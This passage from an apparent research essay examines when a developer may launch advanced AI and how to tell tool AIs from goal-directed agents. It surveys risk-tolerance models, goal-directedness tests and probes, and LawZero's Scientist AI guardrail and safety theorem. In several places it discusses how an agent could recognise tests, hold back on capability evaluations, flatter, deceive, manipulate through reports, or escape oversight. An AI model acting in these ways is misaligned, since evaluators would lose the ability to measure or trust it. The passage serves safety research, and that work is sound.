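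These delays also depend on other assumptions. For a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the table gives a wait of 9.4 years. Discounting future years at 3% lengthens the wait to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait shrinks to 6.7 years. Adding the curvature that Bostrom takes from health economics, a coefficient of 0.26 applied to years of life, raises it to 8.4 years. Jones applies far more curvature to consumption, which is one reason Bostrom's planner accepts so much more risk.

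### A rule for when to stop

A simple rule follows if life after a successful launch is worth so much more than life before it that only getting there matters. Let *x* again be the chance that a launch today would end in catastrophe. If misalignment is the only danger, *x* is the product *p* × *q* from the earlier sections. Let *h* be the yearly hazard of waiting, meaning the chance that whatever is at stake disappears in the meantime, and *s* the yearly rate at which safety work cuts *x*. The chance of reaching the good outcome by launching at time *t* is

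e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *x*).

A short further wait cuts the launch risk at a yearly rate of *s* × *x*. It also puts at risk a launch that would have worked, at a yearly rate of *h* × (1 − *x*). Waiting pays as long as the first amount is larger, so the best moment to launch is when

*x* / (1 − *x*) = *h* / *s*.

Suppose *s* is 0.3, so that safety work removes about a quarter of the remaining risk each year. If the stake is the lives of people now alive, *h* is their ordinary death rate of 0.025, and the developer should launch once *x* has fallen to about 8%. If the stake is humanity's whole future, *h* includes only hazards that would end that future, such as a war that nobody survives, because ordinary deaths don't end it. If *h* is then one in 10,000 a year, the developer should wait until *x* has fallen to about 0.03%.

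| Yearly cut in the risk | Launch at, if *h* = 0.025 | Launch at, if *h* = 0.0001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 71% | 1% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 26% (*s* = 0.3) | 8% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 3.5% | 0.014% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 0.004% |

Except in the top row, the choice of whose losses count changes the tolerated risk by a factor of at least 190. If a misaligned agent were certain to cause the catastrophe, the two results for *s* = 0.3 would mean that developers need to be about 92% and 99.97% confident, respectively, that a system is either not an agent or an aligned one before releasing it.

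A developer starting from a 20% risk reaches 8% after about three years and 0.03% after about 21, so the stricter limit delays the launch by about 18 years. At today's rate of 170,000 deaths a day, some 1.1 billion people would die in that time. On one view, a successful launch could have saved most of them, but on another, launching at 8% would endanger everyone who might ever live for the sake of those 1.1 billion.

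Bostrom's own formula gives almost the same limits for people now alive, differing only by a small correction for deaths after the launch. When safety work achieves nothing, it gives exactly the same 97% limit as the now-or-never model. Troublingly, the rule allows more risk the less a developer's safety work achieves. The developer also estimates *s*, and may profit from an early launch.

Bostrom expects *s* to change over time. Researchers can study only weaker predecessors until the system exists. They can then study the system itself and use its abilities to speed up their work, so he expects a burst of progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of slower gains, then little further progress. A short pause at that stage does more good than the same pause earlier, and in many of his scenarios the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. He sums up the advice as "swift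 to harbor, slow to berth". A company that has finished training a system and is deciding whether to release it is at this stage.

In another version of the model, the developer doesn't know the risk and must learn about it from tests. The best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to hold back if it keeps failing. These tests can expose a terrible system but can barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, so they wouldn't help a developer trying to get the risk down to 0.03%.

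### What one product can justify

These models weigh the whole benefit of superintelligence against the risk. A single product rarely brings that much benefit, so the tolerable risk is smaller.

Suppose the drug designer from the earlier sections would lengthen everyone's life by a month on average. If the average person has 40 years left, releasing it is better than never releasing it as long as the risk of killing everyone is below about one in 500. But the company could also wait a year and test further. About 2.5% of people would die in that year and miss their extra month, so the average person would lose 18 hours of life, or about one part in 19,000 of 40 years. Even if the company counts only people now alive, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if the extra testing lowers the risk of killing everyone by more than one in 19,000.

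A company that argues against delaying a release because people would die in the meantime would have to show how many deaths its own product would prevent, and how many of those it could still prevent if released a year later.

### People who do not exist yet

Much of the criticism of Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that it considers only existing people. One LessWrong commenter rebuilt the model and asked what would happen if people gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. The commenter found the results very sensitive to this.

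Under the formula, if the risk starts at 50% and halves every year, a purely self-interested population launches after 3.9 years, when the risk is 3.4%. If people give up a tenth of their life expectancy, they can wait 9.6 years, by which time the risk is 0.06%. So a fairly modest concern for the future lowers the tolerated risk more than fiftyfold, at least when safety work is that fast. When safety work cuts the risk by only 10% a year, the same sacrifice lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 6%.

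Bostrom replied that governments already behave more as if they served their current citizens than as if they weighed all possible future people equally. They spend far more on services for the living than on nuclear waste or climate change, and they leave debts to their successors. His critic accepted this but thought it irrelevant, because people can care less about future generations than about themselves and still care whether there are any. The calculation above supports the critic, since giving the future even a small weight changes the answer a lot.

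Concern for the future doesn't always favour caution, however. In Jones's model, a planner must adopt AI now or never. If AI brings only wealth, the risk the planner tolerates falls towards zero as the planner discounts the future less. If AI also halves the death rate, the tolerated risk rises above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. The argument for a 90% risk disappears if people can wait 20 years and then launch safely, because later generations would still get nearly all of the benefit. Jones says that it may be best to delay while the risk is still falling.

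### Consent, and what people want

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that people want what the model assumes. If people were asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, he expects most would find the question absurd and few would answer 95%, or even 1%.

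The Australian survey described earlier gives his doubt some support. Half the respondents refused a 1% risk for a benefit that included 20 more years of life, while Bostrom's calculation allows a 33% risk for those years alone.

In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit similarly argued that the surgery comparison has a utilitarian planner decide when to operate, regardless of the patient's wishes. Life expectancy leaves out other things people may want, such as happy lives for their children or for the world not to end.

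Bostrom agrees that people have such preferences, but argues that some of them cancel out, since concern for children favours a later launch and concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He also points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should launch sooner. This is a problem for a majority vote, because healthy young people could outvote those who would die during the delay. It does not show that the old, the sick and the poor would accept the gamble. Nobody seems to have asked them, and poor people whose lives the launch would risk may not get the medicine.

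### Other ways to live longer

The case for haste depends on the assumption that only superintelligence can stop people dying of old age. If medicine could do it without superintelligence, *h* would fall, and so would the tolerated risk. With *s* still at 0.3, cutting the death rate by 90% lowers the tolerated risk from about 8% to 0.8%.

Bostrom says that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch. Critics complained that the paper never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although much depends on it. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, and that expensive treatments would be hard to spread across the world. He agreed that such progress would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile.

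In his 2025 slides, Jones raises the possibility of reducing the risk by concentrating on narrow AI, such as systems for medical research. A drug-design system that really is a tool rather than an agent could deliver some of the longer life that people hope to get from superintelligence, which would weaken the case for accepting a large risk later.

### If a rival will launch anyway

A developer may answer all of these objections by saying that restraint is pointless, since a less careful rival will launch instead. The stopping rule can account for this. Suppose the developer cares about humanity's whole future and expects a rival to launch, in two years on average (a rate of 0.5 a year), a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe. Suppose also that whichever system comes first settles the outcome. With *s* at 0.3, waiting cuts the developer's own risk, *x*, at a yearly rate of 0.3*x*. Waiting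 also adds risk at a yearly rate of 0.5 × (0.2 − *x*), because the rival may launch its worse system first. The two rates are equal when *x* is 12.5%.

So competition raises the tolerated risk from 0.03% to 12.5%, even for someone who gives full weight to future generations. No other consideration in this section loosens a strict limit as much. But the tolerated risk never exceeds the rival's 20%, so competition can't justify launching a system more dangerous than the rival's. The 12.5% figure also assumes that the first launch prevents the second. If both systems launch anyway and their risks are independent, the developer's launch raises the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 30%.

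The rival's speed also depends partly on the developer's, because each company that hurries in response to the other gives the other a reason to hurry. A commenter on a 2022 essay by Nate Soares, discussed below, rejected the idea of a race, arguing that the winner only dies sooner.

Developers could agree to slow down together, or a leader could use its lead to do extra safety work. Bostrom finds the second option attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, though he says current leads are only a few months. A pause imposed by governments could last longer, but he lists many ways it might backfire. Research could move to military programmes or to less cooperative countries. Computing power could accumulate during the pause and make the eventual advance more abrupt. A temporary ban could also become permanent. These risks are reasons to design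 a pause carefully, and they raise *h* somewhat for anyone who expects a bad one. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Why two pessimists have named 50%

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. In a 2025 book, they called for a worldwide ban on developing it. Yet both have said a system would be good enough even if it had nearly a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

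Yudkowsky did so in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay. He had in mind a system that could perform a "pivotal" task, one that would stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. To illustrate the power required, he imagined a system that could destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs, though he said he did not advocate doing this. A weak, harmless system would not be enough, because he expected five others to gain the ability to destroy the world within two years of the leader.

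Someone who thinks humanity otherwise has a 5% chance of surviving should prefer a system that offers 50%. Soares adopted the same threshold in *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* (2022) and rejected the precautionary principle, which he took to forbid risks even when the benefits clearly outweigh them.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares expected a developer to end up at a 50% risk. Yudkowsky thought that nearly all of the difficulty lay in getting from certain death to any real chance of survival, and that anyone who managed this could get the risk below 5% with slightly more effort. Soares compared it to a randomised circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time, which engineers can usually improve a good deal. The comparison is loose, since engineers can run a circuit repeatedly and take the majority answer, but a failed launch can't be repeated. Both believe that alignment is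 mostly one hard problem, so a method good enough for even odds would have solved most of it. If the remaining risk instead came from many separate flaws, going from 50% to 5% could be slow.

The threshold also depends on having no better option. A system with a 50% risk is preferable to near-certain extinction, but a ban that held would be preferable to both, so the same two people can name the threshold and campaign for the ban. The threshold also does not justify releasing an ordinary product such as the drug designer. Releasing it would not stop anyone else from building a dangerous system, so any risk it carried would add to the risk from those systems.

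## How to tell whether a system is an agent

An agent and a tool are hard to tell apart because they can give the same answers. Researchers have disagreed since 2011 about what a very capable tool would look like and whether it would be safe. More recently they have tried to measure how goal-directed particular systems are.

### The Google Maps proposal

Karnofsky's idea of an AI without goals took shape in a phone call and a series of emails. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) disagreed about whether a machine far better than people at predicting the world would need special safeguards. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, thought it would. Karnofsky thought it could simply report what it worked out, as Google Maps does, and wrote a few lines of code to show how. In plain words, the program would:

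1. turn the user's request into a formula for scoring outcomes
2. go through every possible action and predict its outcome from a fixed set of data
3. score each outcome and keep the action with the highest score
4. report that action to the user, along with its likely effects.

An agent would run the same first three steps and then carry out the action itself.

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument from Karnofsky's 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. He argues that nearly all software already separates working out an answer from acting on it, so programmers can leave the action out. In his view, the resulting program would want nothing and have no reason to trick anyone. It might misread a question and rank the wrong answer first, but that would be an ordinary error. If more data would help, the program could report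 that and let people decide whether to collect it.

Yudkowsky replied for the institute that each step is harder than it sounds. No program can go through every possible action. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route, and a planner for open-ended problems would need far more shortcuts, so its plans would depend on which options it considered as well as on how they scored. Some problems also require original research. Mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and researchers took another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20. A planner that outdid people at such work would have to invent methods and write its own code.

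The other steps are no easier. To predict outcomes, the program needs a model of the world that includes the people who will read its report. To score those outcomes, it needs an accurate model of what the user wants. It then has to explain a plan that the user may be unable to understand. The only justification for a move by the chess computer Deep Blue was a search through billions of possible sequences. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, nobody can confirm by reasoning alone that the protein will fold as predicted. Chemists could make and test that protein, but nobody can test a plan for a whole economy before carrying it out.

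Karnofsky's argument is strongest for programs like Google Maps, where an engineer can find the line that reports the route and see that nothing else happens. He noted that the argument depends on being able to separate the steps in the code. Modern language models don't meet that condition, because their developers never wrote a scoring step or a reporting step, and training may have mixed the two together in billions of learned numbers.

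In the comments on the full critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky rejected the slogan that any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent. He allowed that a tool might be somewhat safer, but argued that getting the mathematics right is not much easier for a tool than for an agent.

### What the score measures

Much of the dispute is about whether the program scores what would happen if someone carried out a plan, or what will happen if it reports the plan. Suppose a drug-design program is choosing between two compounds. Compound A would save 1,000 lives, but the company has only a 10% chance of accepting a recommendation to make it. Compound B would save 300 lives, and the chance of acceptance is 90%. A program that scores the plans reports A. A program that scores the effect of its own report chooses B, because recommending A would save 100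 lives on average and recommending B would save 270.

The second program is an agent even though it only prints reports, because it also gains from persuasive wording. If omitting A's side effects from the report would raise the chance of acceptance to 50%, recommending A becomes worth 500 lives.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, relies on the distinction between advice that is best if followed and advice that is most likely to win people over. Because the two can differ, a developer can ask for the best advice without getting manipulation. He adds that competition may still favour systems with perversely appealing messages, which seems likely if customers choose the adviser they find most convincing.

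Scoring only the plans doesn't remove every danger. In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Stuart Armstrong points out that the best plan will usually be a long list of steps, such as funding a laboratory and emailing a politician, so people will depend on the program's summary. They can't pick a good summariser by comparing summaries, because they don't know what each one leaves out. Armstrong also expects many of the best plans to use the AI again, since a very capable AI is one of the most useful resources available. A tool could therefore keep recommending that people give it more power, even if it has no desire for power.

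### Three meanings of "not an agent"

"Not an agent" can mean that a system can act only by printing answers, that nobody trained it to bring about outcomes, or that it has no internal goals. The company's safety claim requires the third meaning.

Suppose the drug-design system can only print text, but was rewarded in training whenever chemists adopted its proposals. Training then favoured any text that got proposals adopted, whether by improving the chemistry or by leaving out side effects. If the system learned to aim at adoption, it has a goal and pursues it by influencing chemists, even though it cannot act directly.

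However, rewarding outcomes doesn't guarantee that a system will have goals. Drexler stresses that a system trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, need not end up seeking rewards. Goal-like behaviour can also appear without this training. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern describes how well GPT-3 could play the part of an agent, even though OpenAI trained it only to predict text.

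| System | Acts directly? | Trained towards outcomes? | Goals inside? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Maps | No | No | No |
| Spam filter that deletes mail | Yes | No | No |
| Text-only drug designer rewarded for adopted proposals | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Language model trained only to predict text | No | No | Possibly, while imitating someone who has them |

A company knows from its own records what its system can do and what training rewarded, but it has to test for the system's goals because it has no record of them.

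### Changing what the answers do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. The paper's main example is a mouse that can step left or right on slippery ice. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and the mouse slips the wrong way 25% of the time, so stepping right gets the cheese 70% of the time and stepping left 30%. If the experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, a mouse that wants cheese will switch sides once it learns of the change.

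A thermostat fails this test because it would still switch the heater on in the cold if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. But a designer who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly say that when an AI system learns by reinforcement, the training process adapts to the effects of the system's actions, but the finished system, whose learned parameters no longer change, generally does not.

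That shouldn't reassure a company much. A finished system can still follow a harmful strategy that it learned in training. A language model can also adapt to a new situation by reading about it in its instructions, without changing its learned numbers.

The company could test whether the drug designer is an agent by asking it to rank compounds by effectiveness, telling it in some trials that a laboratory will make the top compound and in others that the laboratory will make the bottom one. A tool should give the same ranking each time. If the designer reverses its ranking so that the laboratory makes the same compound either way, it is choosing answers for their effect. An unchanged ranking is weaker evidence that the designer is a tool, because an agent might not believe the story or might recognise the test.

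### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes another approach, a formal score for how well an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a particular goal. A mouse that wanders at random scores zero for the goal of getting cheese, and so does any system that can't affect whether it gets cheese. But the score depends on which goals the observer tries, because a mouse that scores zero for cheese may be looking for the exit.

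Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can list all the goals a system might have. A mouse might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or cheese for tomorrow. If two mice compete and one walks away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell or it may be bluffing. They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. A developer could accept this and still test for specific dangerous goals, such as avoiding shutdown, but passing even many such tests would not show that the system has no goals.

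Ability complicates the picture too, since a system may fail at a task because it can't do it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result).

If random stacking gives a 15 cm tower, the model's abilities would allow 18 cm, and it builds 17 cm, the score is two-thirds.

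Researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in spring 2025, in a text-based world of three to five blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower, but each measurement of a block had a typical error of 10%. The researchers also had each model estimate the height of a single block, to see how well it could measure when that was its only task. Most models fell short of a full score, often because they took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score.

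A low score on this test would be only weak evidence that a system is a tool. A system without goals might leave some of its abilities unused, but so might an agent whose goal differs from the one in its instructions. If an agent also held back on the single-block test, that test would underestimate its abilities, and the agent could then get a full score while still holding back.

### Looking inside the network

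In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model moved through mazes drawn in text, one step at a time, towards a goal square. It took an optimal step 97% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 79% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model was heading for the goal.

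The researchers then added a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong steps were towards it. The researchers suspect the model had learned from its training data that keys matter in games. The stakes were trivial, but the model tended to go towards an object that its instructions gave it no reason to pursue.

To see what the model represented internally, the researchers trained probes, small programs that try to read information from a network's activity. On grids of 11 by 11 squares, one probe correctly identified about 76% of the squares, compared with 39% for a simpler, linear probe. On average, 58% of the steps that were wrong in the real maze were right on the map that the better probe recovered. Someone who watched only the steps might have concluded that the model had no goal, when the problem was an inaccurate map.

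The researchers used another probe to look for plans. After the model had finished reasoning, the probe predicted the model's next step 66% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It predicted the first five steps from activity before the reasoning in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% by chance. The researchers could not establish that any of this information controlled the model's behaviour. Editing one layer's activity at the places they had probed had no effect. The model's steps changed only when they edited all layers at once, at particular points in the text.

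The researchers also knew what to look for because they had put the goal in the instructions. A company searching for unintended goals doesn't have that advantage. The linear probe's results show how much a search can miss when the tool is slightly too simple.

A more open-ended method, called LatentQA, is to train a second language model to answer questions about the first model's internal activity, including questions about its goals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this method and warns that the second model may learn superficial patterns instead of reading the activity faithfully. An answer that the first model has no hidden goals may therefore be a good guess based on what models usually contain.

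### Whether there are stable goals to find

Some researchers doubt that current models have stable goals. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) reasoned that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 statements describing outcomes, wrote seven versions of each from worst to best, and had models compare every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each, for about 420,000 questions in each full run. The table shows how often a model passed, meaning that no better version did worse than a poorer one against the same statement.

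| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

They conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' values are. The test is strict, because a single small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure. But even with reasoning, the full GPT-5.4 failed about 40% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with one settled set of preferences.

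*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) distinguishes a model's consistent errors, which would look like pursuit of the wrong goal, from its inconsistent ones, which would look more like industrial accidents. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) objects that varied answers don't prove incoherence, since a coherent system may vary its answers when it is indifferent between the options. Frontier models scored highly for coherence by that paper's method, though this doesn't prove they are coherent. Models that researchers had altered with narrow extra training, which are sometimes reported to hold bad goals, contradicted themselves badly. A detection method that works on those models may therefore fail on a system with stable goals.

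Incoherence is still not a reliable safeguard. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models, and a system can give inconsistent answers to hypothetical questions while steadily pursuing a task.

### What a negative result is worth

Suppose the company starts with a 10% chance that its drug designer is an agent, and its tests would detect four agents out of five and never mistake a non-agent for an agent. If the designer passes, the chance that it is an agent falls to about 2%. That is a useful reduction, but in the earlier example, a company that had done no work on its system's goals needed the chance to be at most one in 50,000. To reach that level, the company would need tests that miss only about one agent in 5,500.

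Nobody can confirm such a low miss rate without thousands of comparable systems known to be agents, and no such collection exists. This is one reason Bengio and colleagues are trying to design a predictor without goals instead of searching for goals in a finished system.

### How a tool becomes part of an agent

Even a perfect test of the model would not cover what customers do with it. Tallinn warned Karnofsky that anyone could connect a tool to a short "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the best next action and carries out each answer. In his example, the program queries the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that building an agent this way would probably be easy. He worried more about people deliberately using a tool to seize power, and thought that connecting Google Maps to a car was "neither easy nor tempting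 to any reasonable person", though driverless taxis now plan routes and drive them.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator described the step from tool to agent as routine. Once a program answers a question reliably, the administrator lets the program act on the answer to minimize human input.

Programmers now routinely build such master programs, which they call harnesses. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), a paper on automating research in cosmology, defines an agent as a language model together with the information it receives and the tools it can use. The system starts from a high-level goal and chooses a series of actions to reach it. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) includes the instructions for a model that plays a game of scientific discovery. The model produces only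 text. Each turn, it reads a description of its surroundings and replies with exactly one action in a fixed format, and that reply moves things in the game.

A customer could do the same with the drug-design model. A short program would repeatedly query the model for the next compound to test, send the order to an automated laboratory and save the result in a file. When a synthesis failed, the whole system would try another route, and it would continue until it reached its target. That system would count as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' test, even though the model alone might be a pure tool.

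The company's claim must then cover the saved results and the laboratory as well as the model. If customers may build loops like this, the chance that some deployed version is an agent is close to 100%, and the company must show that those agents are aligned. It could instead forbid such loops and watch for automated queries, but only while the model stays on the company's servers.

### Whether developers will settle for tools

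Gwern argues that competition will push developers towards agents, because people slow the work down. Suppose the drug-design system needs an hour to propose a compound and a chemist needs a day to review it. Making the system a hundred times faster barely shortens the 25-hour cycle, while removing the chemist cuts it to one hour. The chemist's review may also become less useful as the system improves. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, Gwern says that from about 2007 more and more wins came from exploiting the opposing human's mistakes, such as mouse slips.

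Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and which experiments to run. An agent can always decline to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. This argument proves less than it seems to, because his definition of an action includes even a network's choice of which part of its input to process. That choice can make a tool better without giving it any aim in the world. Choosing experiments is different because it requires acting on the world or asking people to act.

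Drexler, by contrast, expects advanced AI to provide many bounded services, including the development of new ones, without a single agent in charge. A translation system can use broad knowledge of the world and still only translate. Engineering design breaks down into separate tasks, and he thinks human oversight of them adds value. He also sees little competitive reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. He acknowledges that such services could make dangerous agents easier to build, and that preventing agent-like behaviour from emerging among them needs more study.

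The two arguments apply to different decisions. A drug company gains a lot by automating a thousand rounds of testing, but very little by letting a system decide which diseases to work on. It could give up control of the testing and still have people choose the diseases, although a misaligned agent might do harm while running the tests.

So far, developers have mostly done what Gwern predicted. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023) credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the language models of the time, but observed that people were already turning them into agents as fast as they could. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the post, one reader called the models "extremely non-agentic" and was surprised that they had become so general without agency. That description no longer fits in 2026, when agents built on language models write software and carry out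 research.

Drexler was right that agents would be one kind of product among many, since the same model can translate a letter for one customer and run a laboratory for another. But he expected broad abilities to come from combining specialised parts, and today one general model often supplies most of those abilities. This makes it harder to separate tools from agents, because a company that sells the model as a tool has also built the main component of an agent.

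Results from tests in short conversations may not hold when a system works as an agent for long sessions. According to *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), current models do not keep a stable persona through such sessions. A drug-design system that behaved like a tool through a thousand separate questions could behave differently after a week of running a laboratory, so the company would need to test it in that setting too.

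## The Scientist AI: a predictor designed to have no goals

Tests of a finished system can't establish with much confidence that it has no goals, so a developer might instead try to train a system that never acquires any. The most developed plan for this is the Scientist AI, from LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio and colleagues proposed it in a 2025 paper without equations, and followed it in July 2026 with a formal argument that training would be very unlikely to produce a dangerous system.

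LawZero's *The Scientist AI* (2025) proposes a highly intelligent system with little goal-directedness and few affordances. The system would have three uses: helping scientists, checking AI agents' actions before they take effect, and helping researchers build still smarter AI. The drug designer from the earlier sections would fall under the first.

### Separating claims from facts

Ordinary language models learn to write what a person would write, and people sometimes deceive others or protect themselves. The Scientist AI would learn from much the same text, but a step called contextualization would first label every record. It would label direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems as facts, and nearly everything else as "communication acts", which are records of who said something, where and when, but not of whether the statement is true.

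Suppose a flat-Earth website says that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The dataset records only that the website said so. Training rewards the system for finding good explanations of that record, and the design requires it to include the explanation that the claim is true. That explanation fits badly with everything else in the data, so it should get a tiny probability. A false belief shared by a group of people explains the record better. Users can later ask whether the Earth is flat separately from asking what people say about it.

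A neural network called the Predictor supplies the probabilities. Bengio and colleagues write *Q*(*y* | *x*) for its estimate of the probability that statement *y* is true, given *x*. The target for *Q* is the Bayesian posterior, *Pₙ*(*y* | *x*), which is the result of starting with a broad prior over theories of the world, weighted towards simple ones, and updating it on all *n* records by the rules of probability. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly at this scale, so *Q* only approximates it. For harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is.

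The posterior is the single best solution to the training problem, so more computing power should bring *Q* closer to it and therefore, according to the 2025 proposal, make the Scientist AI safer. The proposal cites evidence that current models instead tend to become more deceptive as computing power increases.

### Withholding dangerous answers

The Predictor will estimate the probability of anything, including whether a recipe makes a poison. Separate code, called the Scaffold, releases or withholds the answer. It queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released, and the probability of the same harm if it isn't. If the first probability is too far above the second, the Scaffold withholds the answer.

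LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance of success at 55% and the chance that releasing this number leads to harm at 30%, and the user gets the output "noprediction" instead. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing the number would raise the odds of harm about 42-fold, from 1:99 to 3:7.

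The Scaffold chooses outputs for their effect on the world, so the complete system has a goal even if the Predictor has none. LawZero accepts this because people can read and audit the Scaffold's rules. But the harm estimates still come from the Predictor, which is a neural network, so the guardrail depends on those estimates being honest.

### Training that ignores consequences

The design's main protection against hidden goals is *consequence-invariant* training, in which no update to the Predictor depends on the effects of its deployed predictions. By contrast, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, rewards answers that people rate highly, so a model can learn to flatter.

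A predictor rewarded for being right about the future would have a similar problem. LawZero's example is a Brazilian footballer at the World Cup who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. Consequence-invariant training removes the incentive to make predictions come true by scoring them only against a fixed dataset.

The rule also forbids developers from choosing between saved versions of the network by how well each version's predictions turned out after release. They may record what happened and add it to the dataset for a later training run, as ordinary records. A company that kept whichever version its customers liked best would break the rule, even if it had written the training code carefully.

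Bengio and colleagues also define the property mathematically, as a symmetry. A relabelling renames future events, for instance by swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss, without changing the past or any prior probability. Consequence-invariant training must treat a Predictor and its relabelled version alike. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, partly in response to the published forecast. A Predictor with the mirror symmetry can't steer the number to +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally hard towards −5. It could still steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image. The symmetry therefore rules out only some goals, and the paper does not work out how many it would rule out in a realistic setting.

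### The safety theorem

Training depends partly on chance, such as the random numbers a network starts with, so the same procedure can produce many different Predictors. The theorem limits the probability of getting a dangerous one. The designers choose a harmful event *H*, for instance that the system escapes human oversight, and a limit, *A*_safe, on how much the system may raise the log-odds of *H* (the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of *H*). A Predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than *A*_safe, compared with never answering anything.

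The next step is to sort all possible Predictors into "loss bands", so that those in one band have about the same total error relative to the posterior. Theorem 5.26 then says

νₜ(dangerous) ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell,

where

- νₜ(dangerous) is the probability that the Predictor is dangerous after *t* steps of training
- *R*_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training, when the networks are random
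- *C*_bad is the most by which training multiplies that fraction, in any band and at any step.

In each band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most *C*_bad times the fraction before, which is at most *R*_shell. The average over the bands therefore can't exceed *C*_bad × *R*_shell. If at most one random Predictor in a trillion were dangerous in each band, and training multiplied that fraction by at most 1,000, the chance of a dangerous result would be at most one in a billion. The only hard part is showing that both factors are small.

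### Why coordinated errors should be rare

The argument for a small *R*_shell applies to harms that no single wrong answer could cause. In the paper's example, the Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and *H* is severe harm to 100 healthy users. Harming each user might take 100 replies that the Predictor wrongly accepts, so *H* would require 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

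The low figure in this example depends almost entirely on the errors being independent. Suppose a harmful plan needs only ten wrong judgements, each of which 1% of Predictors make. If the errors are independent, one Predictor in 10²⁰ makes all ten. But if one Predictor in 1,000 has a blind spot for slow-acting poisons that causes all ten errors, the dangerous fraction is at least one in 1,000. Neural networks often make similar mistakes on similar questions, so a shared blind spot seems much more likely than ten coincidences. Bengio and colleagues say that 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. *R*_shell is the actual dangerous fraction, including Predictors with blind spots, so it could be far larger than the example suggests.

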